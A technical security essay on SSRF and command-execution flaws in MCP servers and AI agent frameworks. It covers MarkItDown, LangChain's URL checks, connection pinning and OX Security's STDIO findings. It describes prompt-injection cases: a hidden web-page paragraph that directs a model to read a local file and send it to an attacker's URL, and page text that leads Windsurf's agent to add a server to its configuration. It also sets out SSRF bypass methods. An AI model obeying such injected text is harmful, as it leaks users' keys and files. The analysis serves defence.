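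Researchers at the security company OX Security sent a `tools/call` message to a server on their own machine, without using a model, and received the contents of a restricted file. Their report, *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft*, lists SSH keys, API tokens and AWS credentials among the files at risk. A laptop with no metadata service may therefore still expose cloud credentials, and keys saved in a file often last much longer than a role's temporary ones.

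Microsoft's developers added this ability on purpose. According to the release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github microsoft/markitdown v0.1.1*, `convert_url` became `convert_uri`, and both names now accept `file:` and `data:` addresses. The developers kept the old name for compatibility, so a website that already passed its visitors' links to `convert_url` would also read files from its own disk after a routine upgrade.

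### Flaw or intended behaviour

Microsoft's position makes most sense for someone who runs the server on their own computer. They might ask an assistant to convert a report in their Documents folder or a page on the company intranet, and the converter needs access to local files and private addresses to do this. The server uses standard input and output by default, so it opens no port. In HTTP mode, it listens only on `127.0.0.1` unless the user changes that.

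OX Security reported the file access on 8 December 2025. Microsoft replied that it was "working as designed", because the server has the same privileges as the user who starts it and "does not elevate permissions at any stage". A malicious program already running under that user's account could open the same files without MarkItDown.

OX Security calls the problem local privilege escalation, which seems right for other callers. On a shared computer, a second user can connect to the port and read files that the operating system would otherwise deny them. So can an application that has network access but is blocked from the user's documents. According to the server's README, any process or user on the machine can reach it. In its reply, Microsoft compares the server's privileges with those of the person who started it, but it should compare them with those of whoever sends the request.

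BlueRock's argument is strongest for servers in the cloud. A Microsoft spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading, in a statement that Petri quotes, that the scenario "requires a user to deliberately employ the feature" in a way it was not designed for. This is the weakest part of Microsoft's case, because the address can come from prompt injection rather than from the user.

Snyk's *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* shows how that could happen in a similarly named tool by another developer. A user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden paragraph addressed to the model. The paragraph instructs the model to convert a local file, append the contents to the attacker's web address and fetch the resulting address, all without asking the user. `convert_to_markdown` could perform both steps by itself, since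 one branch can read the file and the other can send the contents out. A given model may or may not obey, but the server does nothing to prevent the attack.

That other tool also received a CVE identifier for SSRF, with a severity of 8.2 out of 10 (NVD, *CVE-2025-5276 Detail*, 2025). Its developer eventually changed the code, and GCVE (2025) now lists only versions before 1.0.0 as vulnerable. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin says that Google, JPMorgan, the French government's digital agency and others fixed an SSRF flaw in their own MCP servers.

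Servers that Microsoft hosts itself have had SSRF flaws too. Tenable reported that a stranger could make the public Microsoft Learn MCP server send arbitrary web requests, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-69435* (2026) describes a critical SSRF flaw in the Azure SRE Agent involving missing authorisation controls. Labelling a server local also doesn't prevent it from being exposed to the internet. The security company TrendAI found 1,467 exposed MCP servers, though that count covers servers of every kind.

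Unrestricted access is reasonable when the person who chooses the address already has all the access the server has. A developer can't assume this when a model supplies the tool's arguments. It would have been safer to refuse private addresses and local files by default, with a setting for users who need the intranet or a particular folder. Microsoft's intended users would then have had to add one line of configuration.

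### Warnings instead of restrictions

The documentation changed more than the software. In August 2025, the README in Nacos' *MarkItDown MCP Server* opened with a neutral description of the package. The version on Glama opens by saying the package is for local use with "local trusted agents", and warns users in capital letters not to expose it to other machines unless they understand the consequences. This README also recommends running the server in a Docker container with Claude Desktop.

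The library's README also gained a warning, which was in place by 30 May 2026 according to Gitpedia's *Markitdown*. The warning compares MarkItDown to Python's `open()` and `requests.get()`, which also access whatever the process can. Its full text, on TypingMind, advises developers not to pass untrusted input directly to the library, and to consider limiting schemes and destinations and blocking private and metadata addresses before calling it.

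This is good advice, but Microsoft's own MCP server doesn't follow it. The server passes the model's argument straight to `convert_uri`, and the library's 2026 code still doesn't check the destination. Assuming "trusted agents" doesn't close this gap, because an agent can read a page its user shouldn't trust even if the user trusts the agent.

DepScope's *markitdown-mcp* lists version 0.0.1a4 of the server in May 2025, and Cloudsmith still showed that version as the latest about eleven months after its release.

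### Schemes, destinations and privileges

The simplest rule is to accept only `http` and `https` addresses, the only schemes a tool for reading web pages needs. This blocks the file branch completely. Users who want to convert local files could have a separate tool that reads from one chosen folder. all2md, a comparable converter, limits its server's file access to an allowlist, according to all2md's *MCP Server*.

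A check on addresses must interpret them the same way as the code that opens them. The Galaxy Project's platform for scientific data analysis lets only administrators use addresses that begin with `file://`, ignoring any leading spaces. But MarkItDown looks only for `file:`, so it would also accept an address with a single slash, which Galaxy's check would miss. Parsing the address and accepting only the `http` and `https` schemes avoids the problem.

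To restrict destinations, Bishop Fox recommends looking up the host, comparing the resulting IP address with a list of private and reserved ranges, and repeating the check after every redirect. Checking the name alone isn't enough, because anyone can register a domain that points to `127.0.0.1`. The documentation for all2md describes a validator that blocks private, loopback and link-local ranges even when the user has enabled remote fetching.

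Such lists are hard to get right. OSV's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) records that the MCP Registry, a public directory of servers, blocked private addresses but failed to block several IPv6 forms, including two that can contain an IPv4 address. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65512* (2025) describes how hostnames and redirects got past the private-address check in mcp-markdownify-server. A later tool by the same developer, mcp-fetch-server, checked the URL in one function and the resolved IP address in another. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) reported a critical SSRF flaw in those two functions.

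Limits outside the program still apply when its own check fails. If the tool runs in a container with no route to internal services, a forged request can't reach them. The Docker container that Microsoft recommends can't read the user's files unless the user mounts a folder, but it can open network connections by default. On AWS, the usual firewall rules, called security groups, don't filter traffic to the metadata service. An administrator has to require IMDSv2, block the address on the machine itself or turn the service off.

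The role attached to an AWS instance limits what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. A page converter seldom needs AWS permissions, so its instance can often run without a role. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* similarly advises limiting each server's file access to specific directories.

### Why the permitted hosts can't simply be listed

An allowlist of hosts would be far stronger than a list of forbidden addresses, and some tools can use one. For example, mcp-atlassian connects a model to Atlassian's Jira and Confluence. Before version 0.17.0, it took the Atlassian site's address from a request header without checking it, so an attacker could redirect its requests. Bishop Fox reports that the fix added an allowlist of domains. An allowlist suits this tool because each company knows the addresses of its own Jira and Confluence sites.

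Nobody can write such a list for a general web reader, because users paste in links from emails and search results, and most lead to sites the developer has never heard of. A short list would refuse most of what people ask for, and a long one would soon include code-hosting and document-sharing sites where anyone, including an attacker, can publish a page. The developer therefore has to permit the whole public internet and refuse everything else.

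Even a perfect version of that rule can't stop a model from sending private data from another tool to the attacker's website inside a URL, because that website has a public address. A company that uses a web reader only for its suppliers' documentation can prevent most of these leaks by allowing only those sites. For everyone else, it's safer to keep private data out of any session in which a model reads pages from strangers.

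## LangChain's URL checks and the requests that followed them

MarkItDown passes an address to an HTTP library without checking where it leads. LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents and other applications on language models, did check addresses, but attackers could still make it contact private addresses. In three of the five cases below, the check was correct, but the request then went to a different destination.

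| Identifier | Package | Advisory (2026) | Severity | Fixed in | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26019 | `@langchain/community` (JavaScript) | 11 February | 4.1 | 1.1.14 | A crawler compared URLs as plain text |
| CVE-2026-26013 | `langchain-openai` (Python) | 11 February | 3.7 | 1.1.9 | Nothing checked image addresses |
| CVE-2026-27795 | `@langchain/community` (JavaScript) | 25 February | 4.1 | 1.1.18 | A permitted address could redirect to a forbidden one |
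| CVE-2026-41481 | `langchain-text-splitters` (Python) | 16 April | 6.5 | 1.1.2 | A permitted address could redirect to a forbidden one |
| CVE-2026-41488 | `langchain-openai` (Python) | 16 April | 3.1 | 1.1.14 | The check and the request each looked up the hostname |

### A crawler that compared the beginnings of URLs

LangChain's `RecursiveUrlLoader` starts at one web page and follows its links, so that an application can load a whole documentation site. Its `preventOutside` option, on by default, is supposed to keep it on the site where it started. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026), the code checked whether links were on the same site with JavaScript's `startsWith`. A crawl that began at `https://example.com` would therefore follow a link to `https://example.com.attacker.com`, which the owner of `attacker.com` controls. `https://example.com@other.example/` also begins with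 the same characters, but its host is `other.example` and `example.com` is only a username. The crawler also did not block links to private addresses, so it fetched them.

The Python version of the crawler had this flaw earlier. Safety's *PyPI* (2024) gives the example `https://example.completely.different/my_file.html`, which, as text, begins with `https://example.com`. An earlier flaw, described in Tenable's *CVE-2023-46229*, let a crawl move from an external server to an internal one. The JavaScript version still compared URLs as text two years after Safety's entry.

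Version 1.1.14 replaced the earlier URL check. NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langchainjs @langchain/community@1.1.14* lists two new functions. `isSameOrigin` parses both URLs and compares their scheme, host and port. `validateSafeUrl` rejects private addresses, localhost and cloud metadata services.

### A permitted address that redirects

Two weeks later, LangChain's developers had to repair the crawler again because of redirects. A web server can answer a request by sending the client to another address:

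```http
GET /sale HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example

HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://10.0.0.12/
```

Many HTTP libraries, including JavaScript's `fetch` and Python's `requests`, then request the second address automatically. The calling program receives the final page and may not detect the redirect.

OSV's *GHSA-mphv-75cg-56wg* (2026) explains that `RecursiveUrlLoader` checked the first address but not the redirects that `fetch` then followed. An attacker could supply a link to a public server, which passed the check, and have that server redirect to a machine on the private network. With `preventOutside` on, the redirecting page has to be on the site being crawled, but many sites have a link tracker that forwards visitors to any address given in its query.

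CVELogic's *CVE-2026-27795* (2026) lists severity scores from scorers who disagreed. One score is 4.1, based on an attacker who needs an account and learns only a little, and the other is 7.4, based on an attacker who needs no account and a serious leak. Either could be right, depending on whether the application shows crawled text to strangers. The description on the same page first gives the safe version as 1.1.8 instead of 1.1.18, so someone who read only that sentence would wrongly think 1.1.14 was safe.

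Version 1.1.18 turns off automatic redirects. The crawler now reads each `Location` header and checks the new address before requesting it, up to a maximum number of redirects.

This repair leaves a larger gap than the one it closed, because `validateSafeUrl` doesn't look up hostnames, according to LangChain's *utils/ssrf*. The function rejects `http://10.0.0.12/`, but an attacker can permanently point a name such as `intranet.attacker.example` at `10.0.0.12` and redirect the crawler to that name, which passes the check.

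### The same mistake in a text splitter

LangChain's Python check was more thorough. Supermodel Tools' *validate_safe_url()* accepts only `http` and `https`, refuses known metadata services and localhost by name, then looks up the hostname and tests every address returned. Supermodel Tools' *_ssrf_protection.py* lists ten forbidden address ranges, including the usual private networks, the loopback addresses and their main IPv6 equivalents.

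One of the functions that relied on it was `split_text_from_url()`, which fetches a web page and divides it at its headings so that an application can index the pieces. OSV's *GHSA-fv5p-p927-qmxr* (2026) shows that it checked the address and then fetched it. Without their optional settings, the two lines were:

```python
validate_safe_url(url)
response = requests.get(url)
```

The second line follows redirects, and nothing checks where they lead. LangChain's developers published this advisory seven weeks after the one about the crawler, so fixing the pattern in one place didn't immediately lead them to the other.

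The 6.5 reflects that this function returns the text of the page. An attacker can read that text only if the application passes it on, for example by showing a summary to the person who submitted the link. Anyone who relied on the function had good reason to think it was safe with untrusted links, because its developers had added the check for that purpose.

The April advisory is also more precise than the February one about cloud credentials. The attacker can reach only Amazon's IMDSv1, because a redirect can't add the headers that IMDSv2 and Google's and Microsoft's services require. The February advisory lists all three companies' services among the crawler's possible targets, although the attack it describes doesn't let the attacker control the headers.

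Red Hat's *Bug 2461733 (CVE-2026-41481)* (2026) rates the flaw high in both priority and severity. NVD's *CVE-2026-41481* lists OpenShift AI and the Ansible Automation Platform among Red Hat's affected products, whose customers may not know about LangChain's text splitters.

### One hostname, two addresses

The flaw in `langchain-openai` could be exploited without a redirect. It was in `get_num_tokens_from_messages`, which estimates how much of a model's input limit a conversation will use. An image's share of that limit depends on its dimensions, so the function downloads and measures any image that a message links to. A developer looking for code that makes web requests could easily overlook a function that counts tokens.

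Before February 2026, it downloaded from any address at all. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2562* (2026), the first repair added `validate_safe_url`, a limit of 50 MB, an explicit five-second timeout and an option to turn image downloads off. The download then worked like this:

```python
validate_safe_url(image_source, allow_private=False, allow_http=True)
response = httpx.get(image_source, timeout=timeout)
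```

HTTPX, the library used here, doesn't follow redirects unless the developer asks it to. But both lines look up the hostname, and the domain's owner can make its DNS server give a different answer each time. An attacker can therefore use DNS rebinding, as with Framelink's server, but here the target is the program that fetches the URL rather than a visitor's browser.

Suppose a message links to `http://pics.attacker.example:8080/cat.png`. The times below are invented, and `203.0.113.7` stands for a public address.

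| Time | Event | Address |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | `validate_safe_url` looks up `pics.attacker.example` | |
| 30 ms | The attacker's DNS server answers and sets the answer to expire at once | `203.0.113.7` |
| 31 ms | The check finds a public address and accepts the URL | `203.0.113.7` |
| 32 ms | `httpx.get` looks up `pics.attacker.example` | |
| 62 ms | The attacker's DNS server gives a new answer | `127.0.0.1` |
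| 63 ms | HTTPX connects to port 8080 on the application's own machine | `127.0.0.1` |

The condition the program checked was true at 31 milliseconds but false at 63. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. The URL string stays the same throughout, so comparing the checked value with the used value would not reveal the flaw.

A comment in `validate_safe_url` mentions that the operating system caches DNS results, which makes repeated lookups fast. Caching would also stop the attack if the second lookup returned the first answer, but the attacker's DNS server sets how long each answer stays valid. NVD's *CVE-2025-31490* (2025) describes the same flaw in AutoGPT, a platform for AI agents, and explains that an answer with a lifetime of zero is never cached. AutoGPT's developers fixed the flaw a year before LangChain's did.

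LangChain's developers had considered the problem before the advisory. A week earlier, Kennedy (2026), in *docs*, proposed a threat model written with the help of AI agents. It listed DNS rebinding among the things the URL check was not guaranteed to prevent. A reviewer thought the check shouldn't be in the document because it was an internal function.

The harm from this flaw was small. GCVE's *GHSA-R7W7-9XR2-QQ2R* (2026) explains that the function passes the response to an image library to read the dimensions, and never returns or logs the content. An attacker might learn from a delay or an error whether an internal port is open, but could not read a password or a cloud credential this way. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) rates the flaw 3.1 out of 10, which seems fair. The same two lines would deserve a much higher score in a tool that returned the page to a model.

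Requiring HTTPS would have made rebinding much harder. The internal service would have to present a certificate for `pics.attacker.example`, which it doesn't have, so the connection would fail before HTTPX sent a request. The requirement wouldn't have protected the text splitter, because an HTTPS page can redirect to an `http` address.

### Two parsers for one URL

Even without a redirect or a malicious DNS server, the check and the request can interpret the same URL as naming different hosts. Orange Tsai, a security researcher, presented this problem at the Black Hat conference in July 2017. InfoconDB's abstract for *A New Era of SSRF* (2017) attributes it to inconsistency between the code that parses URLs and the code that requests them. Tsai used a program that generated test inputs to find flaws in the built-in libraries of Python, PHP, Java, JavaScript and other languages, and in curl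 and wget.

Python still has a pair of parsers that disagree. Woltjer, in *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, notes that `urllib` and `urllib3` can find different hosts in the same URL. A backslash is enough:

```text
http://a.example\@b.example/
```

In a URL containing `a.example\@b.example`, `urllib` treats everything before the at sign as a username and finds the host `b.example`, while `urllib3` ends the host at the backslash and finds `a.example`.

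`validate_safe_url` used `urllib`, but the text splitter fetched pages with `requests`, which uses `urllib3`. If `b.example` were a public site and `a.example` an internal one, the URL would probably have passed the check and reached the internal site without any redirect. OSV's advisory doesn't mention this. Fetching the value that the check returned wouldn't have helped, because that was the original string and `urllib3` would have parsed it again.

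Unusual spellings of IP addresses cause a related problem. Depending on the software, each of these can lead to `127.0.0.1`:

| Host in the URL | How it represents the address |
|---|---|
| `2130706433` | All four parts as one decimal number |
| `0x7f000001` | The same number in hexadecimal |
| `0177.0.0.1` | The first part in octal |
| `127.1` | The two middle zeros left out |
| `[::ffff:127.0.0.1]` | An IPv4 address inside an IPv6 address |

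Searching the URL for the text `127.0.0.1` misses the first four. Looking up the host through the operating system and then testing the result usually handles them, because the lookup returns an ordinary address.

The IPv6 form is harder to check because the lookup returns an IPv6 address that falls outside every forbidden IPv4 range, so the code has to extract the IPv4 address and test that. Developers of Pydantic AI, another agent framework, fixed this problem in stages. Their February 2026 repair, in GCVE's *GHSA-2jrp-274c-jhv3*, looked up hostnames before the request, checked every redirect and always blocked metadata services. In May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-46678* (2026) reported that three ways of wrapping an IPv4 address in an IPv6 one got past the metadata block. In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48782* (2026) added several more. Both sets of bypasses worked only if the application had been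 configured to permit local addresses, and the June ones also needed a network that forwards traffic sent to the wrapped addresses.

Arkadiy Tetelman had pointed out the basic form in December 2019, in a comment on agwa.name's *Preventing Server Side Request Forgery in Golang* (2019). Developers are better off using a maintained library for this test than writing their own list.

### One lookup inside the HTTP client

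The April repairs replaced the separate check with a class called `SSRFSafeSyncTransport`. In HTTPX, a transport is the component that opens connections and sends requests. LangChain's *SSRFSafeSyncTransport* refers readers to its asynchronous twin, LangChain's *SSRFSafeTransport*, for the details. Its method looks roughly like this, with names simplified:

```python
def handle_request(self, request):
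    host = request.url.host
    check_scheme_and_name(request.url)
    addresses = look_up(host)            # the only DNS lookup
    for address in addresses:
        check_address(address)           # raises an error if forbidden
    pinned = httpx.Request(
        request.method,
        request.url.copy_with(host=addresses[0]),
        headers=request.headers,         # the Host header still has the name
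        stream=request.stream,
        extensions={**request.extensions, "sni_hostname": host})
    return self.inner.handle_request(pinned)
```

The code first checks the scheme and compares the hostname with a list of forbidden names. It then looks up the hostname once and tests every address returned. Finally, in a step called connection pinning, it puts one of those addresses into the request in place of the name, so the inner transport has nothing left to look up.

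With this code, the timeline above ends at 31 milliseconds with a connection to `203.0.113.7`. The attacker's DNS server can still change its answer, but the program never looks up the hostname again. If the server returns `127.0.0.1` the first time, the check rejects it.

Testing every address is worthwhile even when the code uses only one, because a DNS answer can contain both public and private addresses, and ordinary clients try the next address if the first doesn't respond. A site with both is either misconfigured or hostile, so a tool loses little by refusing it.

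The two April repairs handle redirects differently. The image download refuses them, which does little harm because a failed download only affects an estimate. The text splitter still follows them because it reads web pages, and many sites redirect from `http` to `https` or from one form of their name to another. HTTPX calls the transport again for each redirect, so every new address goes through the same lookup, test and pinning.

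The main reason to put the check in the transport is that developers then don't have to remember to use it for each request. When the check is a separate function, every developer who fetches an address has to call it, turn off redirects and pass the same value to the check and the request. According to Kennedy's threat model, the old check couldn't ensure that callers used it. A transport runs for every request the client makes, and it works on a URL that HTTPX has already parsed, so a second parser can't read a different host from it. LangChain's *ssrf_safe_async_client* builds a client with this protection, so a developer changes one line and writes the rest of the program as usual.

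The 2019 article on Go put the check at an even lower level, in a function that Go calls after the DNS lookup and just before connecting. That function tests the final address and doesn't have to rewrite the URL.

Pinning ensures only that the program connects to an address it has tested, and the test itself can be wrong. In March 2026, the draft *feat(core): harden anti-ssrf* (Yurtsev, 2026) proposed improvements to the old check. Kennedy found four metadata addresses missing from its list, two of them used by Amazon over IPv6. The ordinary blocked ranges covered all four, so an application was exposed only if it permitted private addresses. Kennedy suggested blocking the whole range beginning with `169.254` so that nobody would have to list each provider's address.

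The policy for the new transport also needed correcting. On 16 April, *fix(core): restore cloud metadata IPs and link-local range in SSRF policy* (ccurme, 2026) put back the metadata addresses and the `169.254` range. This change shipped in `langchain-core` 1.2.31 (tokenfeed, *langchain-core 1.2.31 arrives carrying one ported fix*), so users need that version or a later one to have both April fixes.

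LangChain also deprecated `split_text_from_url()` and told users to fetch pages themselves and pass the text to `split_text()`. This is sensible, since a text splitter doesn't need network access. But a developer who fetches pages with a plain `requests.get` has less protection than the old function gave.

### How the certificate check still works

HTTPS relies on TLS, which encrypts the connection and proves which site is at the other end. The client sends the hostname it wants in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), and the server returns a certificate for that name. The client then checks that the certificate comes from a trusted authority and covers the hostname.

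If a developer pins a connection by replacing `https://shop.example/` with `https://203.0.113.7/`, the client expects a certificate for that IP address. The connection fails because the shop's certificate covers only its name. The developer may be tempted to turn off certificate checks, which would let anyone on the route impersonate the shop.

LangChain's transport avoids this by using the IP address and the hostname separately. It connects to the IP address, and the `Host` header identifies the requested site on a server that hosts several. The `sni_hostname` value supplies the name for SNI and the certificate check, so an attacker who diverts the connection still needs a valid certificate for `shop.example`.

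Rewriting the URL could also let two sites share a connection when the client has checked the certificate for only one of them. HTTPX keeps connections open for later requests and identifies them by the host in the URL, which is now an IP address, and many sites on large hosting services share an address. PyPI's *httpx secure* describes a package that pins the address at a lower level, so HTTPX still uses the original hostname for certificates, redirects, cookies and stored connections. That looks like the better design for a client that visits many sites, though LangChain's is adequate for a single download.

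HTTPX ignores the proxy environment variables when a program supplies its own transport, so a pinned client may fail to connect on the corporate networks that led Framelink's developers to use curl. If the developer does configure a proxy, the company has to enforce the rule on destinations at the proxy.

### Pinning with curl

curl can pin a connection too. Its `--resolve` option takes a hostname, a port and an address, and makes curl use that address instead of looking up the name:

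```js
execFile("curl", ["--resolve", `shop.example:443:${checkedAddress}`,
                  "https://shop.example/terms.pdf"])
```

The URL still contains the name, so curl automatically sends the right SNI value and checks the certificate against `shop.example`. In this respect, curl is easier to pin than HTTPX.

The option covers only the host and port it names. If the developer also passes `-L`, curl follows a redirect to another host and looks up that host in the usual way. A safer tool would leave out `-L`, read the `Location` header from curl's output, check the new address and start curl again. A native library can do all this inside one client, which is more convenient and gives the program more control, but a tool that has to use curl can still use pinning.

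A program can also use curl's library directly. Packagist's *url validator* shows PHP code that passes checked addresses to the library through `CURLOPT_RESOLVE`, its version of the same option. The example extracts the hostname with PHP's `parse_url`, then gives curl the original URL to parse again. If PHP and curl found different hosts, the pinned address would apply to the host PHP found, and curl would look up the other host itself. Giving curl a new URL built from the parsed parts would remove the ambiguity.

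### What pinning does not stop

A pinned client will connect to any public address, so it can still send private data to an attacker's server inside a URL. It also returns the contents of the attacker's page, which may include further instructions for the model.

Data can leak even when the transport refuses a request. The transport has to look up a hostname before it can test the address, and that lookup reaches the domain owner's DNS server. An attacker who gets a model to put a short secret in a hostname under their own domain can read it from that server's log, even if the server returns a forbidden address and the transport never connects. To prevent this, the program has to check the hostname against a list of permitted ones before any lookup.

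Some private services have public addresses. A company may run an administration page on the open internet but admit only visitors from its office network, or a supplier may accept requests only from the company's servers. Lists of private address ranges don't cover these services, and a tool running inside the company sends its requests from an address they accept. The company can add these destinations to the transport's policy, if somebody knows about all of them, or run the tool on a network whose addresses the services don't accept.

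## Launching local tool servers, where running a program is the purpose

A tool that reads web pages can use an HTTP library instead of starting curl. An application that connects to a local MCP server can't avoid starting a program, because the server is a program the user has asked it to run. In April 2026, OX Security showed that many applications let outsiders choose that program.

### How an application starts a local server

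Local servers usually use STDIO, MCP's transport for messages over standard input and output, which Model Context Protocol says clients should support whenever possible. To add a local server, the user or an installer puts an entry like this in the application's configuration:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "weather": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["weather_server.py"],
      "env": { "UNITS": "metric" }
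    }
  }
}
```

The application runs `python` with that argument and environment variable. It then writes requests to the new process and reads its replies. Each message is one line of JSON. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), a page of the July 2026 specification, describes the message format in detail but has no rule about which programs a client may start.

The official libraries start the program as recommended in the earlier cases. The security company Cantina reproduces the code of the TypeScript SDK, which gives Node.js a program name and an argument list, with `shell` set to `false`. That would have protected Framelink's server, but it doesn't help here, because anyone who can write the `command` field can name any program on the machine without using special characters.

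A client also can't tell whether a program is an MCP server without running it and waiting for a valid reply. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that a client given a command that doesn't start an MCP server returns an error only after the command has run. Under the specification, a client should restart a server that exits unexpectedly, so the client may run the wrong program more than once.

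### Who could write the configuration

On a personal computer, whoever controls the configuration could normally type the same command in a terminal. The configuration becomes dangerous when anyone else can edit it. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX's research started with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users configure their own STDIO server. Any command they entered ran on the machine that hosted the agent.

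OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several products with the same kind of settings page. One is LangFlow, a browser-based tool for building AI workflows. Anyone who could open its page could get a session token without logging in and then submit a command. LangFlow is designed for local use, but OX found more than 915 copies on the public internet. Bisheng, another platform, required an account but let anyone register.

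Keeping an application off the internet didn't always protect it. If a visitor to a malicious web page had GPT Researcher on their own computer, the page could make it run a command.

Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, and DocsGPT didn't offer STDIO on their settings pages, but their servers still accepted it. Letta's page displayed only network transports. OX's researchers found the flaw by reading Letta's source code, then edited a request from their browser to include a command, which ran on Letta's production servers.

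The attack on the code editor Windsurf used prompt injection. Windsurf's agent could edit the MCP configuration file, so text on a malicious web page could lead the agent to add a server, which Windsurf then started without asking the user. OX found similar behaviour in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but those tools required at least one click from the user. Their developers therefore didn't consider it a vulnerability, although a user might approve the edit without knowing what it contained.

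The table lists the CVEs that OX Security reported and the fixes given in its advisory and its main announcement, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*.

| Product | Source of the command | Identifier | Repair listed by OX |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | CVE-2026-30623 | Version 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | Anyone who registers | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched |
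| DocsGPT | An edited web request | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |
| Upsonic | A task that passes the allowlist | CVE-2026-30625 | A warning |
| Flowise | A configuration that passes the allowlist | CVE-2026-40933 | Unclear |
| Windsurf | A web page that the agent reads | CVE-2026-30615 | None |
| GPT Researcher | The settings page or a malicious website | CVE-2025-65720 | None |
| LangBot | A logged-in user | CVE-2026-54449 | None |
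| Agent Zero | The settings page | CVE-2026-30624 | None |
| Fay | The settings page | CVE-2026-30618 | None |
| Langchain-Chatchat | The settings page | CVE-2026-30617 | None |
| Jaaz | A network request | CVE-2026-30616 | None |

For Flowise, the advisory marks versions *above* 3.1.0 as affected, which may be a misprint for versions below it. LangFlow and Letta are missing from the table because OX lists no CVE for either. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March. A scanner that relies on CVEs would miss the flaw in LangFlow, one of the easiest of these products to attack.

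OX says it made more than 30 disclosures and ran commands on six live platforms. Its announcement doesn't include the number of products it examined, so readers can't work out from these figures what share of applications have the flaw.

The headline figure of 150 million downloads is an even weaker measure of risk. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report, the figure includes 73 million downloads of the Python SDK, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, a library for building servers. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so one installation can count twice, and many programs that use these packages never take commands from strangers. OX's figure of 7,374 vulnerable public servers is more informative. The 200,000 in the title is an estimate.

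### Why allowing only familiar launchers failed

Flowise, a visual builder for AI workflows, and Upsonic, an agent framework, had defenses against the attack. Both accepted only approved commands, such as `python` and `npx`, and rejected special characters such as the pipe and the ampersand, according to OX Security's *Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) & Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625)*.

The character filter added little, because the SDK starts no shell that would interpret those characters. The list of permitted commands was also weak, because it included launchers, which run other code. One of them, npx, usually downloads and runs an npm package, but it also has an option that runs a command supplied as text. OX used that option to run a forbidden program through npx.

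Blocking the option would have stopped OX's test but not the attack, as the launchers' ordinary arguments show:

| Launcher | Its argument normally names | Someone who controls the arguments can run |
|---|---|---|
| `npx` | An npm package | Any published package, including their own |
| `uvx` | A Python package | Any published package, including their own |
| `python` | A script | Any readable script, or code written in the arguments |
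| `docker` | A container image | Any image, with the machine's folders attached |

Rejecting a leading dash worked for `git_diff` because Git treats a branch name only as data. But a package name determines which code npx runs, and a malicious package can have an ordinary name. A safe rule would therefore have to list specific packages and versions, which amounts to listing the permitted servers.

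### Whose job it was to prevent this

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. flyingpenguin quotes a reply in which Anthropic says that launching programs is an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and that it believes the design represents "a secure default". OX says Anthropic also left sanitisation to developers and declined to change the protocol. LangChain told OX that the application's author must validate untrusted input, and FastMCP's developers said that STDIO starts a process by design.

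A good argument for this position is that a function for starting programs has to accept a program's name, and the string `python` looks the same whether a developer typed it or a stranger submitted it through a web form. Only the application's developer knows where it came from. A fixed list of permitted programs in the SDK would also break servers that run as compiled programs or use an unusual language.

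*If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026), by a co-founder of the security company ARMO, makes the most detailed case against OX. Hirschberg accepts that the CVEs are real but points out that many developer tools run commands from configuration files. Jupyter, the notebook software, has used a nearly identical format since about 2015. VS Code's development containers can run a command on the user's machine when the user opens a folder, which Hirschberg considers worse because it needs no approval. Hirschberg blames the vulnerability on untrusted input reaching such a file, not on the file format.

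OX bases its case on the mistakes that follow when thousands of developers each have to handle this safely on their own. More than ten products contained the same mistake, and OX says the SDK gave their developers no warning. The name `StdioServerParameters` sounds like it describes a connection, while a developer who calls `subprocess.run` almost certainly knows that it starts a program. A safer interface in the SDK could have protected many products at once.

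According to flyingpenguin, OX proposed four changes:

- starting only servers defined in a manifest, a fixed file of server definitions
- blocking high-risk programs by default
- requiring a "dangerous mode" flag for commands with variable arguments
- requiring directories of MCP servers to verify what they publish

The proposal to block high-risk programs is the weakest, because most local servers start through `python`, `npx` or a similar program. The SDK would have to permit these programs, and OX itself had shown at Flowise that a block with such exceptions achieves little.

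A more promising proposal is to block arbitrary commands unless a developer sets a flag whose name states the danger, which reviewers could then search for. OX's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, suggests this in TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. But OX's sample code sets the flag on `python myapp.py`, a fixed and harmless command. If every ordinary program needs the flag, it will appear in every tutorial and developers will stop treating it as a warning. Something similar happened in Node.js, where many developers responded to the new restriction on batch files by turning on the `shell` option.

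A manifest would have been the best of the four. It would have stopped the attacks through settings pages, provided that visitors couldn't add to it, but not the attack on Windsurf, where the agent edited the configuration file itself.

The developers of the hosted applications made the decisive mistake by letting strangers supply a command. But the advice to sanitise input was poor, since it implies that enough filtering can make a stranger's command safe. Flowise's developers did filter commands, and this did not make them safe. The SDK's maintainers could have told developers never to accept a command from a remote user, and offered an interface that made this advice easy to follow, without restricting anyone who writes their own configuration.

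### What changed afterwards

The maintainers have clarified the documentation but have not changed the mechanism. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic updated its security file after OX's first report, adding that STDIO adapters "should be used with caution". Cantina quotes the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026, which describe STDIO as "arbitrary local binary execution".

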